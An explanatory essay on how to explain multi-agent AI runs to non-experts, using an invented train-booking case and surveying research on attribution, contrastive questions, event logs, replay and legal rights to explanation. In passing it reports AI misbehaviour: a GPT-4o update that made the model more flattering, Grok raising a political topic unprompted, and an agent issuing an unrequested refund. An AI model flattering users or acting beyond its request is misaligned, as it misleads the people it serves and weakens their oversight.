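# Explaining what autonomous agents did to people who are not experts

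## What has to be explained, and to whom

An agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions. Today it is usually a language model that can use tools, for example to search a website, read a calendar, fill in a form or make a payment. The model does the reasoning, and the software around it supplies the tools, the memory and the loop that feeds the result of one action into the choice of the next (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, 2026). A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another and together produce an outcome. Some papers use "agentic system" for both a single agent and a multi-agent system.

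Autonomous agents are spreading faster than the means to oversee them. In a 2026 Deloitte survey cited in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature model for governing them. Many of the people who will want to know why an agent did something are non-experts, who use the agent or are affected by it but have no training in how it works.

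*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines an explanation as "an assignment of causal responsibility", a phrase it takes from Miller's 2019 survey of research on explanation. Miller adds that explaining is a social process, in which the explainer passes on enough for the other person to understand the causes. So an explanation can fail by naming the wrong causes or by naming the right ones in a form the listener cannot use.

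### A ticket bought by five agents

Both things happen easily, as in this invented case. A traveller has a meeting on Thursday and asks a booking assistant, made up of five agents, for a train.

| Event | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | User | Asks for the cheapest train in time for Thursday's meeting |
| E2 | Calendar agent | Reads the meeting's start time, 11:00 |
| E3 | Calendar agent | Reads the host's message about coffee at 10:00 and writes "arrive by 10:00" in the shared plan |
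| E4 | Search agent | Drops the £45 train, which arrives at 10:40 |
| E5 | Preference agent | Drops the £95 train (departs 06:10, arrives 08:40) under a saved rule against leaving before 06:30 |
| E6 | Budget agent | Passes £140 against a limit of £150 |
| E7 | Buying agent | Buys the remaining train (departs 07:05, arrives 09:35) for £140 |

The table is a tidied event log. The software surrounding the agents writes the event log, a time-ordered record of actions, inputs and results that many papers call a trace. An agent can separately write a self-report, its own account of what it did and why, which may not match the log.

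No agent in this run broke down. The traveller arrives on time and within budget, but has paid about three times the fare of a train that would have arrived 20 minutes before the meeting. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most research on tracing agents' behaviour starts from an explicit failure, so it misses runs like this one. In the paper's example, a customer asks for news of a late parcel and the agent issues a refund. Nothing has crashed and the customer may be delighted, but the agent acted on a stored memory that refunds had earned good feedback, and the business would want to know that.

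If the traveller asks why the ticket cost £140, one honest reply is the whole log, but the traveller then has to work out alone that E3 led to E4 and that E6 removed no train. Real logs are often longer. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 runs, whose average length ranged from about seven recorded steps in one group to about 22 in another. The longest had 97. The preliminary study behind *DiLLS* (2026), a tool that summarises agents' behaviour in layers, found that even developers often need substantial effort to diagnose a multi-agent system and are left unsure of the result.

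An explanation that gives only the last step is much shorter but nearly useless. Saying that the system bought the £140 train ticket because it was the only one left doesn't explain why it was the only one left.

The one-line summary has a subtler problem. "This was the cheapest train in time for your meeting" sounds right but is false, since the £45 train arrives at 10:40 and the meeting starts at 11:00. "Your rule about early departures ruled out a cheaper train" is true, but it arguably does more harm because the traveller deletes the rule and next time pays £95 instead of £45.

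Language models readily write summaries like these. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise raw logs in a single pass. Human raters accepted 73% of the summaries as containing the essential information but judged 46% unfaithful to the log. The study used only 26 logs, all from question-answering tasks, and a light model, so a stronger model may well do better. Still, a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell whether it is correct, even if it sounds complete.

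A better short answer would be that the calendar agent took the host's message about coffee at 10:00 as your arrival time, which ruled out the £45 train because it arrives at 10:40. This explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the behaviour, whether or not it sounds convincing. It is also multi-hop, because the cause reaches the outcome through intermediate events and agents, from the message to the shared plan, then to the search, and then to the purchase. Ordinary software has such chains too. Dix, Turchi and Wilson, in *Towards Explainable User Interfaces*, describe a window that opens for no visible reason. It opened because a file had finished downloading, and the download began because the user had double-clicked an icon some time earlier.

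The same answer can be given as a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different. In this case, the system would have bought the £45 train if the calendar agent had kept 11:00 as the deadline. The seven events are consistent with this but don't prove it, because a log contains only what did happen. *GroundEval* (2026), a test of agents that includes "what if" questions about event logs, accepts a causal link between two events only if they share an identifier, such as an incident number, even if they happened close together. In the ticket run, for example, the budget check comes immediately before the purchase but has nothing to do with the missing £45 train.

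A reason card puts these pieces into a short panel with a fixed form: the outcome, its main causes, the evidence for them and what would have changed it. The term describes the format and has no settled definition. Even a good card is limited to what the log recorded. Wang and colleagues, reviewing 90 studies of agent logs, warn that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. For example, E3 records that the agent turned coffee into a deadline, but not whether the traveller wanted the coffee.

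### Explaining a prediction and explaining a run

Researchers built most of the standard tools for explaining AI for a simpler case, in which a model receives an input x and returns a single output, y = f(x). For example, a model might classify a job advertisement as IT or not IT. The natural question is which features of the input (here, words) influenced the classification, and in which direction.

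Two widely used methods answer it with scores. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the original near a single input, and uses the simple model's weights as the explanation. SHAP divides the credit for the output among the features. For a feature i, it computes a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) over subsets S of the other features, where v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are available. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested the job-advertisement case and found sensible scores, with "software" counting towards IT and "accounting" against it. When the researchers disturbed the data, the ranking of words was stable for a simple classifier, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and less stable for a neural network, with a correlation of 0.61.

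Chaduvula and colleagues write an agent run as a sequence of states, actions and observations, (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), and treat success or failure as a property of the whole sequence. *TREX* (2026), a paper on agents that learn by trial and error, similarly says that an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences, whereas an ordinary model's output depends on individual data points.

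Zhu and colleagues argue that SHAP fails here because it needs a meaningful result for every subset of the parts, and n parts have 2ⁿ subsets. The seven events of the ticket run have 128 subsets, most of which describe nothing that could have happened. In one, the buying agent pays for a train that nobody requested. In another, the search agent enforces a deadline that nobody wrote. The agents also don't contribute in shares that add up. Removing either the buying agent or the search agent would mean no ticket, so it makes little sense to ask what fraction of the purchase each one supplied.

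Chaduvula and colleagues tested the contrast on 50 airline customer-service tasks. A language model read each log and marked the run on six yes-or-no points, such as whether the agent had used its tools correctly. The researchers then trained a small model to predict success from those marks and applied SHAP to it. SHAP produced a reasonable ranking of what mattered across all the runs, but it did not show what went wrong in any particular run. The ranking could also mislead, because correct tool use came third, close behind the top two, even though tool faults were more common in successful runs (45%) than in failed ones (32%), apparently because the agent recovered from many of them.

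The test was a little unfair to SHAP, which received six labels per run and no steps, so it could not identify a particular step. The labels also came from an AI judge, the results are correlations, and the paper's counts of successful runs disagree slightly (28 in one table, 31 when calculated from the percentages). The case against feature scores rests more on Zhu and colleagues' argument than on this experiment.

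That argument does not rule out every kind of scoring. An agent built on a language model reads its history as text, and it can still read that history after a message is deleted. Qian and colleagues use this by revealing the history one item at a time and recording how much each new item raises the probability of the action the agent finally took. The score of item i is log p(a | C₁…Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁…Cᵢ₋₁), where a is the action and the C's are the items. On eight runs they constructed for the purpose, the method identified convincing causes of the agent's behaviour.

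Chen and colleagues tested a version of this method in a larger trial, alongside a second method that removes one item at a time and measures how much less likely the action becomes. The table gives the share of runs in which each method ranked the labelled main cause first.

| Action to explain | Removing items: cause directly before | Removing items: steps in between | Revealing items: cause directly before | Revealing items: steps in between |
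|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task action | 100% | 12% | 100% | 47% |
| Unsafe action | 85% | 37% | 41% | 30% |
| Refusal | 95% | 45% | 18% | 13% |

The two perfect scores mean little because those runs had only two candidates to choose from. In the other runs, the methods are less accurate when the cause is further from the outcome. Zhu and colleagues describe how an error at one step narrows the reasoning two steps later, affects the choice of tool two steps after that, and shows up as a failure only at the seventh step. In the ticket run, the decisive message comes four events before the purchase, and buying a ticket is an ordinary task action, the category in which removing items did worst. The figures should be read with some caution because Chen and colleagues made the labels with AI help and concede that other causes would sometimes be defensible. They also leave multi-agent systems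 to later work, so we don't know how well either method would work with five agents.

Even with a correct score, the traveller would know only that the host's message mattered most, not how a remark about coffee came to cost £95. To show how that happened, the explanation has to follow the links from one event to the next, which are in the log.

### Users, affected people and developers

Most existing tools serve developers, who can read a log and usually want to find a fault. Vineis and colleagues know of no earlier framework for making an agent's decisions transparent to end users, though parts of the work on developer tools carry over.

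A user gives the system a goal and lives with the result. In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) argue that because the system has acted on the user's behalf, the user needs to know what actions it took as well as how it arrived at an output. The user may not know whether an outcome came from a coordinating agent, a specialist or an outside tool, and a display of every step can be too much to review. Jang and Sundar also expect people to take agreement among agents as a sign of quality. Their position paper bases this expectation on earlier psychology rather than a trial with agents, but the ticket run makes it plausible. A user could take the lack of objections from the five agents involved in the booking as five opinions in its favour, even though each did only its own narrow job and none checked whether the deadline was right.

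A person affected by an outcome may never have used the system. The host wrote a friendly message about coffee, and an agent treated it as a deadline. If an employer is paying, someone in accounts will find £140 on an expense claim. Neither of them can look up the traveller's saved rules, and perhaps neither should be able to, so an explanation that suits the traveller may be wrong for them.

What follows is about users and affected people, and discusses developers where their methods supply the material. An expert's approval is a poor substitute for testing an explanation on these readers. Zhu and colleagues cite 2023 work by Han and others in which laypeople's trust depended on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while domain experts' trust depended on how well it matched what they already knew. Non-experts also ask different questions from one another. The traveller, who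 remembers seeing a £45 train, needs to hear about E3, while a clerk who finds a £95 train on the same morning needs to hear about E5, and neither answer is much use to the other person.

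## Finding out which question the reader is asking

A traveller who asks "Why did the ticket cost £140?" could mean several things. One who saw the £45 train wants to know why the assistant didn't choose it, while one who expected a say over any fare that high wants to know why the assistant didn't ask first. An accurate explanation of the 10:00 deadline helps only the traveller who saw the cheaper train.

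*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to one another, and its 2019 journal version became a standard reference for the field. Its main finding is that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, though they often leave the alternative unsaid. This is called a contrastive question. Philosophers call what happened the "fact" and the alternative the reader had in mind the "foil".

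In one of Miller's examples, Elizabeth opens a door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

The right explanation of the ticket also depends on what the traveller is asking. If they want to know why they didn't get the £45 train, the answer is the 10:00 deadline that the calendar agent took from the host's message. If they are asking about the £95 train, the answer is the saved rule on early departures. If they expected the assistant to ask first, the answer is the budget check at E6, which ruled out no trains but let the £140 fare through. A traveller with no alternative in mind needs the broader explanation that only one train both arrived by 10:00 and followed the departure rule, and that it cost £140.

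Contrastive questions are often easier to answer than open ones. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whose argument Miller adopts, points out that the explainer needs to give only the difference between the fact and the foil, and can leave out what they share, such as why the traveller needed a train at all. Miller adds that much earlier software answered a contrastive question with two complete explanations and left the reader to find the difference.

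The foil can also lie outside the run. The traveller might ask why a colleague paid £45 to attend the same meeting, or why last month's ticket cost £60. The seven events are not enough to answer either question, because the difference may be in the colleague's messages or last month's fares.

Miller's claim that people request only contrastive explanations is probably too strong. Van Bouwel and Weber, two philosophers whom Miller cites, hold that some questions have no foil. They think people ask those mostly out of curiosity, and ask contrastive questions when something surprises them. An explainer who always assumes a foil will sometimes misread the question.

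### Working out the foil

Lipton showed that reading "why £140?" as "why £140 and not some other price?" doesn't help when the foil is unclear, because a full answer has to list every cause. The software can instead guess the foil from what would have looked normal to the reader. If the traveller had the £45 train on screen a minute earlier, that train is a fairly safe guess. Otherwise the assistant can ask whether the traveller expected a cheaper train, a different time or a chance to approve the price. Answering takes one tap, whereas a wrong guess leads the assistant to give a true answer to the wrong question, and the reader may not notice.

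The questions people often ask are not necessarily the ones whose answers teach them most. User studies by Lim and Dey, which Miller cites, found that "why not" questions were common among users of context-aware applications, which act on what they sense about a user's situation. In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed over 200 participants examples of a system's behaviour with one type of explanation or none, then tested how well they understood the system. Explaining why the system had acted as it did led to better understanding and more trust than explaining why it had not acted differently, though people given the second type of explanation still performed adequately.

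This is less of a problem for Miller than it seems. The researchers chose which explanation each person saw, so a "why not" answer didn't necessarily match what that person was wondering. They also tested knowledge of the system as a whole, while the traveller is puzzled about one ticket. Still, the result is a reason not to drop the plain "why" answer altogether, particularly for someone who will use the assistant again.

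### Kinds of question, and what readers do with the answers

*Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) sorts questions into three groups: "what" and "why"; "why not" and "what if"; and how to get a better outcome. The table splits these into five and applies them to the ticket.

| Question | What the answer has to supply | In the ticket run |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The outcome, in terms the reader can check | The assistant bought the 07:05 train, arriving at 09:35, for £140 |
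| Why? | The main causes | Only one train arrived by 10:00 and respected the rule on early departures |
| Why not something else? | The difference between the outcome and the alternative | The £45 train arrives at 10:40, and the assistant had taken 10:00 as the deadline from the host's message |
| What if? | The outcome after one stated change | With a deadline of 11:00, the assistant would probably have bought the £45 train |
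| How do I prevent it? | A change that the reader can make and would want to make | Tell the assistant to use the meeting's start time as the deadline, unless you want the coffee |

Some questions are harder to answer than others. The event log shows directly what happened. Miller ranks "why" as the hardest of the basic questions because the explainer has to imagine that certain events had not happened and work out what would have followed. The answer in the fourth row includes "probably" because no one has yet re-run the system with a different deadline.

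Good advice on prevention depends on what the traveller wanted, which the log doesn't record, so the assistant has to ask. If the traveller never meant to have coffee with the host, the fix is to correct the deadline. If they did, the £45 train was never suitable, and only relaxing the departure rule would have saved money. The need to ask may be partly why answers of this type are scarce. Čyras and colleagues reviewed explanation methods across the branches of AI that reason with explicit rules and symbols, and found many for the first two groups of questions but few that told people how to get a better result.

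They also argue that the purpose of an explanation depends more on what the recipient will do with it than on who the recipient is. Someone in accounts checking an expense claim wants the price, the limit and perhaps the other fares that morning. The coffee matters little for that check. The traveller who wants to correct the assistant needs to know the one setting or misunderstanding worth changing, and the other six events distract from it.

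A reader who wants to contest an outcome needs more evidence. Suppose the traveller asks the company behind the assistant to refund the £95 difference. Being told only that "the system applied a 10:00 deadline" gives the traveller nothing to dispute. The traveller needs the wording of the host's message, which anyone can read to judge whether it set a deadline.

A person who is learning how the assistant behaves wants a rule for predicting the next booking, such as "the assistant may treat a time mentioned in a message as a deadline". Miller calls learning the primary function of explanation, and cites the psychologist Fritz Heider's view that people look for a stable model they can use for prediction and control. One run is weak evidence for a general rule, so the sentence needs "may".

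The explainer also has purposes, and they can conflict with the reader's. Miller distinguishes explanations from justifications. A justification, such as "This train leaves you 25 minutes before coffee", shows that a decision was good but not necessarily how the system reached it. Miller also suggests that a convincing but less likely explanation may sometimes be better than the true cause when the aim is to win trust or prompt positive action. This is hard to accept for a system that spends other people's money. A traveller trying to correct or contest the purchase needs the real cause, and a persuasive substitute would leave the deadline wrong for the next trip.

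Selecting a few causes is a more defensible way to be incomplete. Miller reports that people almost never expect to hear every cause, and that they are good at picking one or two from a very long list. Their choice is biased, and it depends on what they believe the listener already knows, which is the sense in which explanation is social. An explanation for the traveller should mention how the calendar agent read the message, which they don't know about, but it can leave out the meeting on Thursday, which they arranged. Showing the whole chain of causes on a screen is therefore not the same as explaining it, and Miller doubts that lay users could interpret such a chain however the designers presented it.

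### Reasons and causes

A reader who asks "why?" may also want to know what something was for. The philosopher Daniel Dennett separates this question, "what for?", from "how come?". In his examples, which Miller repeats, planets are round because of physics, not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to roll.

People make a similar distinction when they explain each other's behaviour. According to the psychologist Bertram Malle, on whom Miller draws heavily, a person's reasons are the goals and beliefs on which they based their decision to act. A mere cause produces behaviour without such a decision. "I left at six to make the meeting, which I thought began at nine" gives reasons, even if the meeting actually began at ten. "I was late because I overslept" gives a cause.

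In the ticket example, the calendar agent had the goal of supplying an arrival time and something that worked like a belief that the traveller was due at 10:00. That belief explains E3 even if it was false. If the search agent had lost the £45 train because a website failed to load, there would be a cause to report but no reason.

In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) used 14 short animated driving scenes, seen from above, to study whether people want reasons from machines. In one scene, a car turns right past a building that blocks its view and then stops for pedestrians. They asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in seven scenes each, and told half of them the car was self-driving. For each scene, every participant wrote four answers: a plain description, an explanation of the car's actions in terms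 of its goal, an explanation of what influenced them, and a change to the scene that would have made the car act differently.

Another 382 people then rated the 986 answers that were not plain descriptions. Each rater saw one scene and 13 answers, and every answer received five to seven ratings. The researchers averaged the scores for satisfaction, completeness and detail into one measure of quality.

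Raters preferred answers about goals or influences to answers about changes. The advantage was small, with coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 in a model of ratings on a five-point scale. Of the features raters scored, the best predictor of quality was how much the answer seemed to address the car's goals, desires or intentions. Even when participants only had to describe what the car did, 38% of their descriptions mentioned a purpose, with phrases such as "waited to let the pedestrians cross".

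The title emphasizes purpose a little more than the strongest evidence supports. When the researchers varied what they asked writers for, asking for goals did no better than asking for influences. The evidence for a special role for purpose is the correlation between purpose and quality, but the same person scored both, so someone who liked an answer may have scored it higher on each. No one tested whether the raters understood the car better afterwards. "What if" answers can also work well in other settings. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne, on a program that judged whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, in which people were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones. Counterfactual explanations suit a simple rule with a threshold better than they suit driving on a busy road.

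One objection to explaining an agent's actions by their purpose is that it credits software with intentions. "The assistant wanted you to be on time for coffee" suggests a considerate helper who thought about your morning, when a language model turned a sentence into a deadline. A reader who pictures that helper may trust the software too much next time, or blame it for something its builders are responsible for.

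Gyevnar and colleagues reply that people already talk this way about machines, as a convenient shorthand, whether or not they believe the machine has a mind. For example, people say that a laptop won't talk to the printer. In the study, explanations written about a "self-driving car" scored no differently from those written about a "car", on quality or on how much purpose raters saw in them. But all three questions behind the quality score, as the paper prints them, refer to a self-driving car. The quality comparison is therefore between two groups of writers, and doesn't show how readers would rate explanations of a human driver.

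A better reply, which doesn't depend on what people find natural, is that an explanation can state a system's goal without implying that the system wants anything. Someone told the assistant to find the cheapest train in time for a meeting, and someone gave the calendar agent the job of setting an arrival time. The explanation can report those goals as facts, as in "The calendar agent, whose job is to set your arrival time, read the message about coffee as a 10:00 start." If no instruction or record contains a goal, the explainer shouldn't supply one.

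This matters more with several agents, because the outcome may not be anyone's goal. Miller describes a category of explanation, from Kass and Leake, for events such as a rise in a city's crime rate, where each offender acts intentionally but none intends the rise. Similarly, each of the five agents did its own job and none aimed to spend £140. An explanation of the run can give the purpose of each step, but it has to use causes to show how the steps added up to that total.

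People wanted to know the purpose behind a system's actions before language models existed. Čyras and colleagues recount how early expert systems, which applied hand-written rules, explained their conclusions by printing the rules that led to them. Critics complained that this left out the system's goals and strategy, and the next generation of systems added them. Printing an agent's log for its user repeats the mistake of leaving out goals and strategy.

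### What builders and workers ask for

Builders of multi-agent systems tend to expect different things for themselves and for their users. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built such systems on language models and used them at work. Eight had technical jobs, and the rest worked in roles such as product management and design.

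They wanted developers to be able to see everything. One wanted to know what an agent knew each time it made a decision, because that is where errors can get in. For users, they mostly proposed summaries and a clear statement of the system's limits. One remarked that companies list what a product can do but very rarely what it can't. They disagreed about the form. One suggested that if the agents work by exchanging messages, the user should be able to scroll through them as a group chat, but another objected that agents talking to each other is no reason to make the interface a chat.

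The catch-22 in the title is about timing. One builder said that transparency is essential before a business can depend on such a system, but that customers first want proof that it works, so transparency comes later. Another said that developers usually start thinking about transparency once something has gone wrong. By then the run is over, and the team may not have recorded what it needs to explain the run.

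The interviews show what builders think users need, which may not be what users need. A summary of how the system works, with its pros and cons, helps someone decide whether to adopt it, but it doesn't explain why this traveller's ticket cost £140. The builders often described user explanations as a way to build trust, a purpose the reader may not share. But they also suggested stating the system's limits, and a warning that the assistant may read times in messages as deadlines would have prepared the traveller for this mistake.

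Workers who use AI systems gave more specific answers. In *The AI-DEC*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2024) ran hour-long design sessions with 16 people in healthcare, finance and management. Each person picked the five kinds of question that mattered most in their job, then built explanations from cards covering content, format, timing and direction of communication.

Many workers wanted to know what to do next. A loan officer designed a tool for testing whether a different input would raise the loan amount. A radiologist asked for the safest next steps. Workers also valued "why not" factors when they explained decisions to colleagues, and wanted the AI to provide them too. The design also depended on the audience. An emergency physician made one version for fellow experts, with metrics, examples and counterfactuals, and another for patients, which explained causes in simpler steps with metaphors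 and diagrams. A recruiting director wanted full explanations at first and shorter ones as people got used to the system.

One physician wanted explanations that identified who had done what, because when work stalled, staff couldn't tell whether a colleague had ignored the system's information or the system had malfunctioned. The sessions were about ordinary decision-support software, but this request fits multi-agent systems particularly well. The sample is small and its members know their fields, so their preference for metrics may not extend to someone buying a train ticket. Lee and colleagues recorded what people asked for but didn't test whether it helped them.

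People who oversee agents ask what an agent was authorised to do and who authorised it. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with 10 specialists in AI governance and a survey of 370 executives. About 76% of the executives rated audit trails of an agent's logic and sources as critical or highly critical, and 80% said the same of safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy. The interviewees wanted to know which permissions an agent had at the time, who owned it, and which other agents it had contacted. Elsayed and Jones both work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, so the figures may overstate demand. Unlike a traveller, an overseer of the booking assistant would ask who allowed it to spend up to £150 unsupervised, and would probably never ask about the coffee.

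### What the law requires

For some decisions, people have a legal right to an explanation, and the law partly settles which question the explainer must answer.

In the United States, a lender that turns down a credit application must give the applicant its reasons or tell them they can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal ones. The lender cannot just cite its internal policies or say that the applicant missed the qualifying score, because neither answer explains why the applicant fell short.

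Regulation B doesn't fix the number of reasons a lender must give, but according to its official interpretation, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to creditworthiness. But the lender can list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant. This answers the applicant's question "why?" but may leave them to work out "how do I prevent it?" alone.

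The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted that right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. It might be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have altered the result. If a company objects that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides'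 interests.

This ruling is useful for explaining what agents did because, under it, a full list of steps does not count as an explanation, but a counterfactual may.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. The deployer must explain clearly and meaningfully what role the system played in the procedure and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes uses in hiring, education and credit. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

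It is unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, with most of the Act. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as the *National Law Review* reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The postponement covers the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets the duties for them. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading the right has existed since August 2026. But it depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the rules that decide this don't apply yet, so it is doubtful that anyone can use the right before 2 December 2027.

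None of this is likely to help the traveller. Buying a train ticket is not applying for credit, the assistant is not on the Annex III list, and overpaying by £95 is hardly comparable to a legal effect. If the same five agents were screening job applicants, someone could miss out on an interview because of a misread message, and the employer might have to explain it.

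## Recording what happened in an event log

An employer in that position could explain the lost interview only if the software had kept the misread message and recorded what the agents did with it. Wang and colleagues point out that later analysis cannot faithfully recover evidence that the software did not record during the run. Builders therefore have to decide what to record before anyone asks a question.

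### What one entry has to contain

The short table of the ticket run is not enough, because for E4 it lists only the agent, the train and the arrival time. A complete entry for E4 might look like this (the clock time and version number are invented).

| Field | Entry for E4 | What a reader loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event and time | E4, Monday 14:02:31 | Where the event falls in the run |
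| Who acted | Search agent | Which agent to correct |
| Action and exact arguments | Remove the £45 train (arrives 10:40); latest arrival allowed 10:00 | The test that the train failed |
| Input to the agent | The request in E1, the shared plan ("arrive by 10:00"), a timetable with three trains | Whether the agent could have known that the meeting starts at 11:00 |
| Result | Two trains left, at £95 and £140 | Whether the removal took effect |
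| Versions | Model name and release; version 12 of the agent's instructions | Whether the same thing could happen today |
| Messages | List of two trains sent to the preference agent | How the decision reached the next agent |
| Lineage | Deadline from E3; trains from the timetable search | Where the 10:00 came from |

If the log omitted the exact arguments, nobody could answer "why not the £45 train?" A reader would see that the agent rejected a train arriving at 10:40 for an 11:00 meeting, but not whether the reason was the arrival time, a tight connection or a lack of seats.

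Losing the lineage is a subtler problem. The answer would end at "it arrives after 10:00", and a reader would have to guess that the deadline came from E3. If the traveller also has a saved preference for arriving an hour before meetings, that rule gives 10:00 too, and only the lineage shows which of the two the search agent was following. The traveller needs to know because changing the saved preference won't stop the assistant from misreading messages.

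Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, measured how much fields like these matter. They generated 312 runs in which a chain of software components had to update one record, such as an order. In 216 of these runs, they made one component choose a reference to the wrong record. Nothing seemed wrong until a later component looked up the reference and the system changed the wrong record. Five AI models then tried to find the step where the error began.

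With the full log, the models found the origin of the failure in 34% to 97% of the faulty runs, depending on the model. The researchers then cut the log to a few generic fields from two common logging standards, OpenTelemetry and OpenInference. The models still noticed almost every failure but located its origin at most 0.5% of the time. They nearly always blamed the step where the damage appeared, which in the ticket run would mean blaming the buying agent.

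Hiding only the faulty choice (which reference the component had picked) reduced accuracy to zero for all five models. Hiding the material that linked references to records reduced it by 19 to 80 percentage points. The zero is unsurprising because Zhu and Pu built the faulty runs in pairs that become identical once the choice is hidden, so no reader could have told the two apart. They also tested the models on 218 logs of failures that had not been planted. The models found the decisive step in only 10% to 24% of these cases with the content visible, and in none with it hidden.

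Many logs record what each agent produced but not what it was given. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with both inputs and outputs, then tested how removing the inputs affected diagnosis. An AI model that could search the log correctly identified the step at which failure became unavoidable in 30% of runs with the full log, and in 19% without the inputs. They also reviewed 184 failures from an earlier collection that had kept only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably find the responsible step in at least 21% of them. In the ticket run, the input to E4 shows that the search agent was never given the 11:00 start. It applied the deadline it received, so the mistake was made earlier in the run.

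Both studies tested AI models looking for faults, so they indicate what someone could recover from a log, not what a traveller would understand.

The versions field is easy to neglect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that an OpenAI update in April 2025 made its GPT-4o model noticeably more flattering. The next month, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. Both products kept their names, so a log that recorded only the product's name would not have shown either change.

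The results recorded in an event log have to include failures. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up a customer's orders, but gives generic advice when the lookup service rejects its request because it has sent too many. If the log omits the rejection, the generic advice looks like the agent's choice.

### Rebuilding, replaying and forking a run

Most systems write their log as a by-product and keep their working state elsewhere, in prompts, databases and program memory. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source system built by Nakajima in which the log is the authoritative record and the software calculates the current state from it. Programmers call this event sourcing. A bank balance can similarly be calculated from the list of payments in and out.

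The log is append-only, meaning the software adds entries but never edits or deletes them. If the calendar agent later corrected the deadline to 11:00, E3 would stay unchanged and a new event would record the correction. A reader could still see which deadline the search agent had when it dropped the train.

The state after event eₖ is Sₖ = f(Sₖ₋₁, eₖ), where f is a fixed rule for applying an event to the previous state. Starting from an empty state and applying f to each event in turn rebuilds the state at any point in the run. The ticket assistant's state contains a 10:00 deadline and two trains after E4, and the same deadline and one train after E5.

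Replay repeats this calculation over a whole log. Language models complicate this because the same prompt can produce different text each time, so ActiveGraph records every model response with a fingerprint of the complete request (the instructions, messages, model name, available tools and required output format). When the same request comes up during replay, the software returns the recorded response instead of calling the model. An exact replay therefore reproduces the model's original responses, but it isn't evidence that the model would give them again.

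If someone has since edited the prompt or switched to a model with a different name, the fingerprint no longer matches. In permissive mode, ActiveGraph makes a fresh call and records new events. In strict mode, it stops at the first event that differs from the log. If a provider updates a model without renaming it, the fingerprint still matches, so replay returns the old responses and nobody would notice the update until the software made a new call.

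That is a problem for forking, which copies the log up to a chosen event and then continues live with something changed. Nakajima gives the example of changing one setting at step 150 of a 200-step run, where the fork makes no new model calls for the earlier steps. Forking the ticket run before E4 could show what an 11:00 deadline would have led to. But if the model has been updated since the original run, the two branches may differ because of the update rather than the deadline.

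Actions in the outside world need care too. Replaying E7 returns the recorded receipt without buying anything, but a fork that runs the purchase live would buy a second ticket unless the builders replaced the payment tool with a dummy.

As it runs, ActiveGraph also records which component made each item in the state, and it can link each event to the one that triggered it. In a demonstration, the system researched three sample companies, made 103 model calls and logged 671 events. A reader can trace a claim in the resulting memos, such as one company's revenue growth, back to the source document and the model request that produced it.

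The name "caused_by" slightly overstates what the pointer records. The pointer shows what triggered an event, which is more informative than time order but doesn't identify the cause of the outcome. In the ticket run, the pointer from the purchase at E7 would lead only to the budget check at E6.

Timing alone is even weaker evidence of what happened. In *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) imagine a cleaning robot left alone in a room with a vase that is later found broken. The robot's log records only when its bumper touched something. Collisions with walls come about 30 seconds apart when it crosses the room and 5 seconds apart when it turns. A collision after 15 seconds suggests that it hit the vase, but it may instead have hit a cat, which then jumped into the vase.

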